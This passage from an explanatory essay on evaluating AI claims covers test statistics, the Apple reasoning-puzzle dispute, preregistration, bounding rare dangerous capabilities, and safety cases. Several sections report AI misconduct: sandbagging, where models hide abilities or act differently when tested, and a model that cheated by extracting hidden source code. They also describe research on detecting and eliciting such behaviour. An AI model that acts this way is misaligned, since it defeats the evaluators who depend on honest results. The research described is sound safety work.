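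Counting undecided results as either support or refutation would often produce the wrong verdict. If every result that didn't support the claim counted as a refutation, a system that really fixes 90% of bugs would fail a 50-task test 57% of the time. If every result that didn't refute the claim counted as support, a system that fixes only 75% would pass a 200-task test about 60% of the time. An undecided result is too weak for the company to advertise 80% or for its critics to call the claim false.

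The next step is to test more bugs, and the testers need to plan this too. If they keep adding tasks and stop as soon as the interval falls on the side they hoped for, they will be wrong more often than a 95% interval implies. They can instead run one larger test, or run a second test on new tasks and analyze its results separately.

These limits also apply only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks are 50 bugs, each in four nearly identical versions, and the system always solves all four versions or none. The test then gives only as much information as 50 tasks, and the limits become 184 and 136 successes instead of 172 and 148. Running the same 50 bugs four times each causes a similar problem if the system usually gets the same result every time.

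### What if the test was at fault?

A company whose system solves 140 of the 200 tasks can reply that the tests rejected correct fixes, that the prompt was poor, or that the time limit was too short. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. An experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

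When a prediction fails, it is sometimes right to blame something other than the claim being tested. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had put it. They tried the same explanation for Mercury and spent decades looking for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Both explanations were reasonable because astronomers knew where to look for the missing planet. Blaming a model's failure on a bad prompt is a poor explanation if nobody specifies which prompt would have been good.

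The remedy is for the claimant and the testers to agree beforehand which excuses will count and how they will check each one. For the bug-fixing test, they might agree on the following:

- **Bad prompt:** The company writes the prompt itself and tunes it on separate tasks. After that, it can't blame the prompt.
- **Short time limit:** The testers rerun 40 randomly chosen failures with four times the limit. If at least ten now succeed, the company may make a new claim about the longer limit and have it tested on new tasks.
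- **Faulty grading:** Engineers who do not know how the system did review all 200 tasks, and the testers drop every task with faulty tests.

The last check has to cover successes as well as failures. Suppose the company reviews only the 60 failures and finds that 16 had faulty tests. Dropping those 16 leaves 140 successes out of 184, or 76%, and the verdict changes from refuted to undecided. If the company then reviews the successes and finds that 20 passed only because the tests were too lenient, dropping those as well leaves 120 out of 164, or 73%, and the claim is refuted again.

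An excuse that nobody listed before the test may still be true. The company can cite it to justify another test, but the verdict on the first test should stand.

### Does the score reflect the ability?

A system may solve 86% of the tasks and still lack the ability people infer from the score. To refute that inference, testers need a case where using the ability would give a different answer from using a shortcut that scores well on the original tasks.

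BERT, an early language model, relied on shared words to judge whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested it on pairs such as "the doctor was paid by the actor" and "the doctor paid the actor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary test but far below the 50% expected from guessing on these pairs. Models trained with some examples of this kind did much better, so the result refuted a claim about what the original models had learned but was little evidence of what they could learn.

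In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks. A benchmark fails if a system can pass it without the mechanism behind the claimed ability. One easy way to check this is to give the benchmark to a program that plainly lacks the ability, such as one that counts shared words. Kalaitzidis also fails a benchmark that cannot uniquely identify a system with the mechanism. That condition is hard to meet for reasoning, because nobody knows what its mechanism is. He says his own method would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as criteria derived from the method.

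For current models, the more common worry is contamination, so testers alter published questions or use new ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics exam for school pupils. People did better on the 2025 edition, which suggests that it was no harder, but the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training data. The evidence is modest because each edition has only 30 questions.

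A planned version of this test could use 200 published and 200 new problems that people find equally hard. The claimant would predict that the model's score would be at most five percentage points lower on the new problems. If the model solved 180 of the published problems and 150 of the new ones, the drop would be 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. That would refute the claim that the score on published problems is a fair guide to new ones. It would not show that the model lacks the ability, since 75% on unseen problems is still a good score.

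### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues, who were all working at Apple, are better known for their experiments with puzzles. They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used four puzzles that can be made harder step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
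- **Checker Jumping:** Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping. With n checkers on each side this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Ferry pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and accuracy fell to almost zero for both kinds on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less working, though they had plenty of room for more.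 Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise, and that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, replied that the experiments were at fault. He argued that some solutions were too long for the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, but the one for 13 takes about 82,000. Answers sometimes included a statement that the model was stopping to keep the answer short. He also objected that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving puzzles that have no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints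 the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

The first two objections were partly right, and a revised version of Apple's paper omits the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs. But the collapse mostly happened on smaller puzzles. An eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate. The models mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

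Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stop because they misjudge how much they can write. This is Duhem's problem again, because a misjudged limit can explain failures that the real limit cannot. Researchers can check this explanation, though, by seeing whether the failed answers break off early or contain an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error with eight disks typically comes at around move 40, which looks more like a mistake than stopping early.

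Small slips may also add up. A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right and never corrects itself has less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. But a constant chance of slipping does not fit the results very well. If the first error usually comes at around move 40, errors should also be common in the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but Claude solved that almost every time. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. This rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but a model's most probable next word can also be wrong.

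Later work gave each side some support. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few steps at a time, and the models still struggled at around eight disks. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, the models managed more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat that holds at least four people, and with such a boat a simple routine works for any number of pairs: two pairs cross, and one pair brings the boat back. Long solutions can therefore be easy, so success with 100 pairs does not show that a model can solve the short but tricky puzzle with three pairs.

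Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), went much further by changing the system around the model. For each move of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, they made fresh calls to a language model, gave it the rule for choosing the move, and selected among several answers by vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This refutes any claim that systems built from language models cannot carry out such long procedures, but not the narrower claim that one model working alone fails partway through.

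Neither side had said beforehand what would prove it wrong. A natural falsifier for Apple's claim would be a reasoning model that keeps solving solvable puzzles as they grow, with answers that fit comfortably within the limit. A model that wrote a program would not count, because Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools to test the model's own reasoning. They ran some tests that could have gone against them, such as the one without randomness, but only after critics had raised the objections.

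Repeated failure on short, solvable puzzles would falsify Lawsen's claim that the failures came from the design of the experiments. The models' failure on River Crossing with three pairs seems to be such a case. Lawsen points out that some puzzles require more search per move than others, which explains why they are hard but does not show that the test was unfair. His 15-disk Tower of Hanoi program is also weak evidence, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the models had probably seen the solution many times.

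The evidence supports only the claim that, without tools, particular models from early 2025 could not reliably write out solutions to these puzzles beyond a modest size. Apple's suggestion of fundamental barriers and Lawsen's conclusion that limits on answer length explain the failures both go well beyond that claim.

### Recording the rules in advance

Preregistration means recording the claim, the test and the decision rule before the results are known. In most countries, people who run clinical trials must first register their methods and analysis plans with a regulator, and many psychologists now do something similar voluntarily. A public preregistration would have forced both sides of the Apple dispute to say which failures they would blame on reasoning and which on the test.

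People who test AI systems have many chances to pick a flattering result. Suppose a tester tries a model in 11 configurations, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is then 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) notes that experiments on AI agents are cheap and easy to scale. That makes it easy to run several versions and report only the best.

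NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks compares documenting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. Its first group of practices covers setting an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks to match. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, goes further and proposes that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and allowed deviations before a run. They would also record the score they expect and how that expectation will limit their later interpretation.

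Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a step-by-step protocol with six phases:

1. Set the goals, including what would count as success.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it in a time-stamped repository.
4. Run pilot tests and collect the data.
5. Carry out the planned analysis and check how robust it is.
6. Draw conclusions, explain every departure from the plan, and file the final report beside the original.

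The registration can be private, which is useful when the plan describes tests for dangerous abilities. To let outsiders check later that the plan hasn't changed, the evaluator can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file that will almost certainly be different if anyone edits a single character. The hash proves that the plan existed by the time the hash was published, but the evaluator may already have run the test. A dishonest evaluator could also register several plans and reveal only the one that worked.

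Registering a test before the models it will be run on exist makes cheating harder. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, the configurations, the exclusion rules and which kinds of future model would qualify, then tested the six eligible models that came out later. Nobody could have run those tests in March, so readers do not have to trust the researchers about the order of events. The method is less useful to a company that must soon decide whether to release a model it has already built.

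Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who preregister a test can still explore, and may depart from the plan if they can explain why. Preregistration only shows which findings they had planned to look for. This is a reply to the usual objection that fixed rules miss surprises. For example, a plan written before METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol might have had no rule for a model that extracts hidden source code, although this cheating was one of the most important things METR found. An unexpected finding can then become the registered hypothesis of the next test.

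That reply works well for research, but it is less convincing when a sale or release depends on the verdict, because a claimant can nearly always find a clear explanation for a convenient change of plan. For such decisions it is better to list the permitted deviations in advance, as *Evaluation Cards* proposes, and to report the verdict under the original rule alongside any revised verdict. Gringras and Salahshoor took a similar precaution in their study of outdated AI papers, linking each result that would count against them to a particular statement in their abstract and listing their departures from the plan.

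Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol does not suit urgent tests, purely exploratory work or routine checks with settled rules. It also takes more effort than writing a report at the end. Five of their six worked examples are existing studies that they fitted to the protocol afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that people can fill in the forms, but we don't yet know whether doing so makes AI evaluations more accurate.

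## What does it take to show that a system cannot do something, or never fails?

A developer may want to show that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack, and a hospital may want to know that its software never gets a dose wrong. The developer has to rely on tests in which the model never succeeded, and the hospital on tests in which the software made no errors, but the arithmetic is the same. One such success or error is enough to refute "cannot" or "never", whereas a claim that a system fixes at least 80% of bugs can survive many failures.

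### How much does a run of failures prove?

Suppose a system has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the record leaves plausible:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

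| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |
| 29,956 | Just under 0.01% |

If one attempt succeeds, testers need 473 attempts in total to conclude that the success rate is below 1%. That one success makes "cannot" false, so they can claim only that the system rarely succeeds.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares such numbers with the sizes of eight widely used test suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has only 2,100. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, testers would need nearly 300,000 clean trials. If a harm may be that rare, Kaur thinks developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

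Whether a rate below 1% is low enough depends on how often someone can try. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) observes that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries after release than in testing, so tests can miss failures even if they use the right kind of query.

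The formula can also be used to work out how many failed trials are needed to cover a given number of attempts. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that 100 attempts would have at most a 5% chance of producing any successes. The success rate per attempt must then be no higher than about 0.051%, which takes 5,841 failures in a row to establish. Testers who want this level of assurance need about 58 failed trials for every attempt they want to cover.

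For a task with several steps, it also matters what the system loses when it fails. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues divided one task into four milestones and started two early Gemini models from a prepared state at each. Both models failed all ten runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that, at 97.5% confidence, such a record is still compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone.

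If every failure sends the system back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 16,600. The chance of completing the task then stays below 1% for 169 attempts at a milestone, or 185 by a more exact calculation. But if the system keeps its progress after each milestone, the same 40 failures support that 1% limit for only ten attempts. Both results assume the system does no better at milestones it reaches by itself than at the prepared ones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues did not test that assumption. They cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones understated how often models completed the whole task.

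### Are 300 runs 300 trials?

If a tester runs a model 30 times on each of 10 tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the 300 runs contain no more information than 10 independent trials. The upper bound is then 26%, not 1%.

Most cases are in between. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 77, and the bound is 3.8%. Kaur points out that this correction is only approximate for such bounds. If every run failed, the results also have no variation from which to estimate ρ, so testers have to take it from other tests or assume the worst case, ρ = 1.

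Trials in interactive tests are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from the beginning, preferably with a different expert. Kaur thinks evaluators who overstate their results are most likely to do so by counting each message as a separate trial.

Reports can also leave it unclear what the testers counted. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts (1.2%) drew a response from Claude 2, a 2023 model, that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive responses, and the testers sampled five for each prompt. Kaur notes that nobody can work out the share of harmful responses from the published figures.

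### Negative results that were too small

The rule of three is a special case of a test that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* Testers first choose a safety threshold, such as a 1% success rate, and assume that the system's true rate is at least that high. They conclude that the rate is lower only if a system at the threshold would be unlikely to succeed so few times. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the capability is absent.

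The power of a test is the chance that it reaches this conclusion when the conclusion is true. A system that never succeeds always passes a test that requires 299 failures in 299 trials. A system with a true success rate of 0.5% is also below the threshold but has only a 22% chance of passing. With ten trials, no system can pass, because even ten failures leave success rates up to 26% plausible.

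Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The tests were too small to support those claims, though the models may still lack the capabilities.

They also describe a sequential test, in which testers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks, so this is legitimate, unlike adding tasks until the result looks good. Suppose the testers compare a success rate of 1% with one of 0.1%. After each result, they divide the probability of all the results so far at a 0.1% rate by their probability at a 1% rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. If the true rate is 1% or higher,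 the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the testers can stop if it reaches 20 and conclude that the rate is below 1%.

That takes 332 failures in a row. One success would raise the number of failures needed by about 250, but it would not end the test. A test of fixed size that tolerates one success needs 473 trials, so the sequential version needs about 30% fewer when the system never succeeds. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction at up to 40% when the capability is absent.

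Testing for several capabilities requires still more trials, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by mistake. One standard correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, divides the permitted chance of error among the tests. To keep the total at 5% across ten capabilities, testers allow 0.5% for each, which raises the number of failures required per capability from 299 to 528.

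### Can a finite test certify a whole task family?

These calculations treat each trial as a random draw from the tasks the claim is about. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when a finite sample can support a claim about a whole task family. It defines a capability as a property of the system's behaviour across that family, such as its average or worst error.

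Average performance is the easy case, because testers can estimate it from a random sample of the tasks users will send, however the system works inside. If the same system serves several settings that have nothing in common, testers have to sample each one separately, so ten settings require about ten times as many tasks as one.

Testers need fewer tasks when the settings overlap. Suppose one school sends a tutoring system 80% algebra and 20% geometry questions, and another sends the reverse. Testers can draw half of their questions from each subject and reweight the results for each school. If the system gets 90% of the algebra and 60% of the geometry right, its average is 84% for the first school and 66% for the second. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of tasks needed depends mainly on how well a single sample can cover all the settings, and grows only slowly with the number of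 settings.

A test on one kind of question doesn't by itself show how a system will behave in settings with different questions. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of the queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

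Perfect performance on a rule-like task is much harder to certify. Two-digit addition has only 8,100 ordered pairs, so a tester can try them all. But there are 2⁶⁴ ordered pairs of 32-bit whole numbers (those below about 4.3 billion), or about 18 billion billion. A system that is always right and one that is wrong only on a block of about a million of these pairs would give identical answers unless a test fell in that block.

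Wu and colleagues prove this. Applied to this example, their result means that no method using fewer than about 4.6 trillion tests can reliably tell the two systems apart, even two times in three. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help. Knowing that the system is fairly simple does not help either, because a very small program can produce a block of errors like this.

The result applies to black-box tests, in which testers see only the answers. It limits what such tests can guarantee for every possible system, but a real system may not have its errors hidden in such a block. For a shop's till, a million errors among 2⁶⁴ pairs would hardly matter. A modest random sample can show that the error rate is below 0.1%, but not that the system never errs.

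Extra assumptions can make certification possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether certain positions in a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s. If testers know that a system computes some parity function, but it computes the wrong one, it will fail on exactly half of all possible strings. Ten random tests would miss this with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The assumption guarantees that any error is widespread. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for an ordinary language model, but testers might get one for a system that passes every sum to a calculator whose design they can inspect.

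The proof also applies to "cannot". A system that succeeds only on a small set of inputs that the testers never try looks exactly like a system that always fails.

### Failures of the test

Even a perfect random sample measures success only under the prompts, tools and training the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, in its first published test, exploited 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers put the same model in a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. More trials in the first harness would only have narrowed the interval around 5%.

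A model may also do worse than it can because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model conceals its true capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found leading models can behave differently under evaluation and can adjust their performance to resemble a weaker model. A developer could also cause hidden underperformance by accident, for instance by trying and failing to remove dangerous knowledge.

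Testers can judge a negative result by measuring how often the same procedure finds the ability in a model known to have it, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose a team succeeds with such a model in 90% of campaigns and could never succeed with a model that lacks the ability. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the tested model has the ability by a factor of ten. If the team succeeds in only 10% of campaigns, a failure barely changes the odds. Kaur says that almost no developers report this rate. The rate can be misleading, because the tested model may recognise the test when the control model does not.

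### Can further training establish an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can establish a minimum for what a system can do, but not a maximum. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, and later prompts, tools or training may succeed where earlier ones failed. Further training may expose a known skill that a model conceals, but testers cannot train a model on examples of an attack that no human has thought of.

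Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more optimistic about tasks where people can check the result. Testers train the model on some examples of the task and measure it on others. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sets out what has to be true for this to give an upper limit:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
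2. The demonstrations or grades are good enough for the training to penalise underperformance.
3. The training then removes it.

The first step can fail if the model underperforms only on a task that is missing from the training set. The second can fail if the model can do better work than its human graders can recognise. The third is plausible because "stop underperforming" is a simple change that may need few examples. Redwood Research accepts that training may not remove underperformance completely, but says a safety margin can cover what remains.

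The two positions are closer than they appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided those testers are better than any likely attacker at getting results from the model. Redwood Research similarly compares the testers' skill and labour with the attackers'. It also limits its conclusion to a fixed setting and wants developers to repeat the tests as methods improve. Developers can do this only while they control the model, since nobody can recall a model that has been published or stolen.

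Barnett and Thiergart differ from Redwood Research mainly over systems that might act on their own. Barnett and Thiergart think such a system could use abilities its testers never found. Redwood Research treats this as an empirical question that researchers can study with models they have deliberately made to underperform.

Training can also teach a model something new, so if a model improves after a thousand examples, testers may not know whether they uncovered an existing ability or created one. Mistaking a new ability for an old one is fairly harmless when they are estimating an upper limit on what the model can do, because it makes the estimate too high. It is a serious problem when they are trying to decide whether the model was hiding an ability.

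### Experiments with models that underperform

Researchers often use password-locked models for such experiments. They train the model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then measure its full ability with the password and check how much of that ability a tester recovers without it.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations, ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed and three that were honest, and the other had to tell them apart. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team had classified only one correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and classified all three honest ones as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

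Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in all the underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. Training on different tasks did not work, which supports Redwood Research's first condition. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically. The evidence is also limited because both underperforming models in the main contest came from the same original model, and the tests had clear correct answers.

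Other methods change a model's internal activity while it runs, instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested one such method on models that other researchers had locked and released. The method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, but 44% in Gemma-2-9B.

Further training does not always work well either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four versions of Mistral. Two were password-locked. Circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, had made the other two underperform. The figures show accuracy after each method. "Light" training adjusts a small set of added numbers, and "full" training adjusts the whole model.

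| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Light training | Full training | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% | 51.6% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% | 57.1% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% | 39.2% |

Putting five worked examples in the prompt did far better than training on the password-locked models, but training did about twice as well as the examples on the circuit-broken base model. The training results also varied a lot between repeated runs. A tester who used only full training on the second model would have underestimated it by about 34 percentage points.

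These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that a little training is enough. The models differ in size (Taylor and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters), and the studies may also differ in how they trained the locks and tried to remove them. For now, testers who want an upper limit have good reason to try several methods and report the best result. All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, and researchers deliberately made them underperform, so the success rates may not apply to a frontier model that underperforms for another reason.

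### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments, which hold that a system could not perform a set of harmful tasks even if nobody tried to stop it. Such an argument occasionally needs no test. For example, anyone who knows how GPT-2, a text model from 2019, was built and trained can conclude that it cannot process audio.

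Most inability arguments do depend on tests, and so on assumptions that the tests cannot establish by themselves. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to state and defend three in particular. For a claim that a model cannot break into a company's network, they would be:

- **Threat coverage:** The testers considered every way in which the model could get in or help someone else to.
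- **Proxy validity:** A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real break-in. This is false if there is a way in that does not require the tested skills.
- **Adequate elicitation:** The testers got enough out of the model that its failures reflect its limits and not theirs.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, if the testers understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way at present to justify them for a system acting on its own. If a developer also wants the argument to cover its next model, it has to assume that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for testers to notice.

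They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and have outside experts review the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems stop if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, this rule would probably stop a good deal of development. A regulator could require publication without the automatic halt, and readers would still learn what a claim of inability depends on.

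A large safety margin makes the assumption about elicitation easier to defend. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument can be strong if the system falls far short of what the harm would require. Suppose a model would need to score 60% on a test to be dangerous, and testers got it to 40%. That 20-point margin is not reassuring, because the choice of method alone changed one Mistral model's score by 34 points, and a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points. The argument would be much stronger if the best of several serious attempts reached only 2%, though a gain as large as GPT-4 Turbo's would still overturn it.

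*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as weak in one respect: how well they will hold up as AI improves. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Some developers already say only that they "cannot rule out" a capability, and such a developer has to base its safety case on something else, such as its safeguards.

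## How strongly should a claim be worded, given the evidence behind it?

A developer who says it "cannot rule out" an ability is wording its claim to fit weak evidence. Claims of success should be fitted to their evidence just as carefully. That evidence can improve in at least six ways as it progresses from a single success towards reliable use.

### Six dimensions of maturity

Repetition is how often a result has recurred, and breadth is how much of the task family the tests covered. Independence depends on who ran the test and what they stood to gain. Openness is how much outsiders can check, including the questions, transcripts and grading. Realism is how closely the test resembles the work the claim is about. Predictive success, which usually comes last, means that earlier results correctly forecast what happened later.

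Evidence can be strong on one of these dimensions and weak on another. A developer can run its own benchmark ten thousand times without making the evidence any more independent. METR's review of AI-written fixes was independent and fairly realistic, but not broad. Improving one dimension can even weaken another. Publishing the test questions makes a test more open but risks contamination, and realistic trials tend to be small because they are expensive.

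Much of the published evidence comes from a single source and omits details needed to reproduce it. *Evaluation Cards* covers about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

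### What do existing scales grade?

Engineers often use technology readiness levels, which NASA began to develop in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 4, they have tested components in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual operation. The scale mainly grades how realistic the test conditions are. It gives no success rate, and the person who assigns the level may work for the manufacturer. A chatbot that millions of people consult about their health could qualify for level 9, even though a randomised trial found that such chatbots did not help people identify their conditions.

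Medicine has a system called GRADE for rating how certain researchers can be about a treatment's effect. Its four ratings are high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished, or indirectness, meaning the studies involved different patients or outcomes from those of interest. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. They rate each outcome separately, so the same drug may have high-certainty evidence about blood pressure and low-certainty evidence about strokes.

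GRADE's suggested wording also varies with the certainty of the evidence. A reviewer writes that a treatment "reduces" strokes when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate, and "may reduce" them when it is low. The strength of a recommendation is judged separately from that certainty. Doctors can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient would otherwise die. Similarly, a developer can have good reason to act on weak evidence of danger.

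*Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI companies. Higher levels give more confidence in an audit's findings. The paper recommends the lowest level as a general baseline and the next one as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels grade the audit, so an audit could reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safety practices are poor.

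### How AgentStripes separates a rating from its evidence

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools in a loop. The scale rates one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 stripes. The paper uses "capability" unusually, to mean features of the agent's engineering such as "a run cannot continue without limit". A high rating therefore would not mean that the agent is good at its job.

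Assessors rate each of 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and separately record how they know:

| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nobody could assess it | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | The assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
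| E5b | Tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

For each capability, with rating r and evidence credit e, the agent earns

c = (r / 3) × e

A weighted average of these values, with more weight on capabilities whose absence could do more harm, gives a score out of 100. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe.

Multiplying the rating by a weight for the evidence partly undoes the separation between them. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described scores 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues acknowledge this and report the ratings and evidence levels separately beside the score.

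Three gates can hold an agent below the level its score has earned:

- **Basics:** An agent gets no stripes if it lacks a documented purpose, instructions for running it, clear descriptions of its tools, or basic protection for passwords and keys.
- **Safety:** It gets at most one stripe if any of the applicable safety capabilities, such as limits on consequential actions, has a rating below 2.
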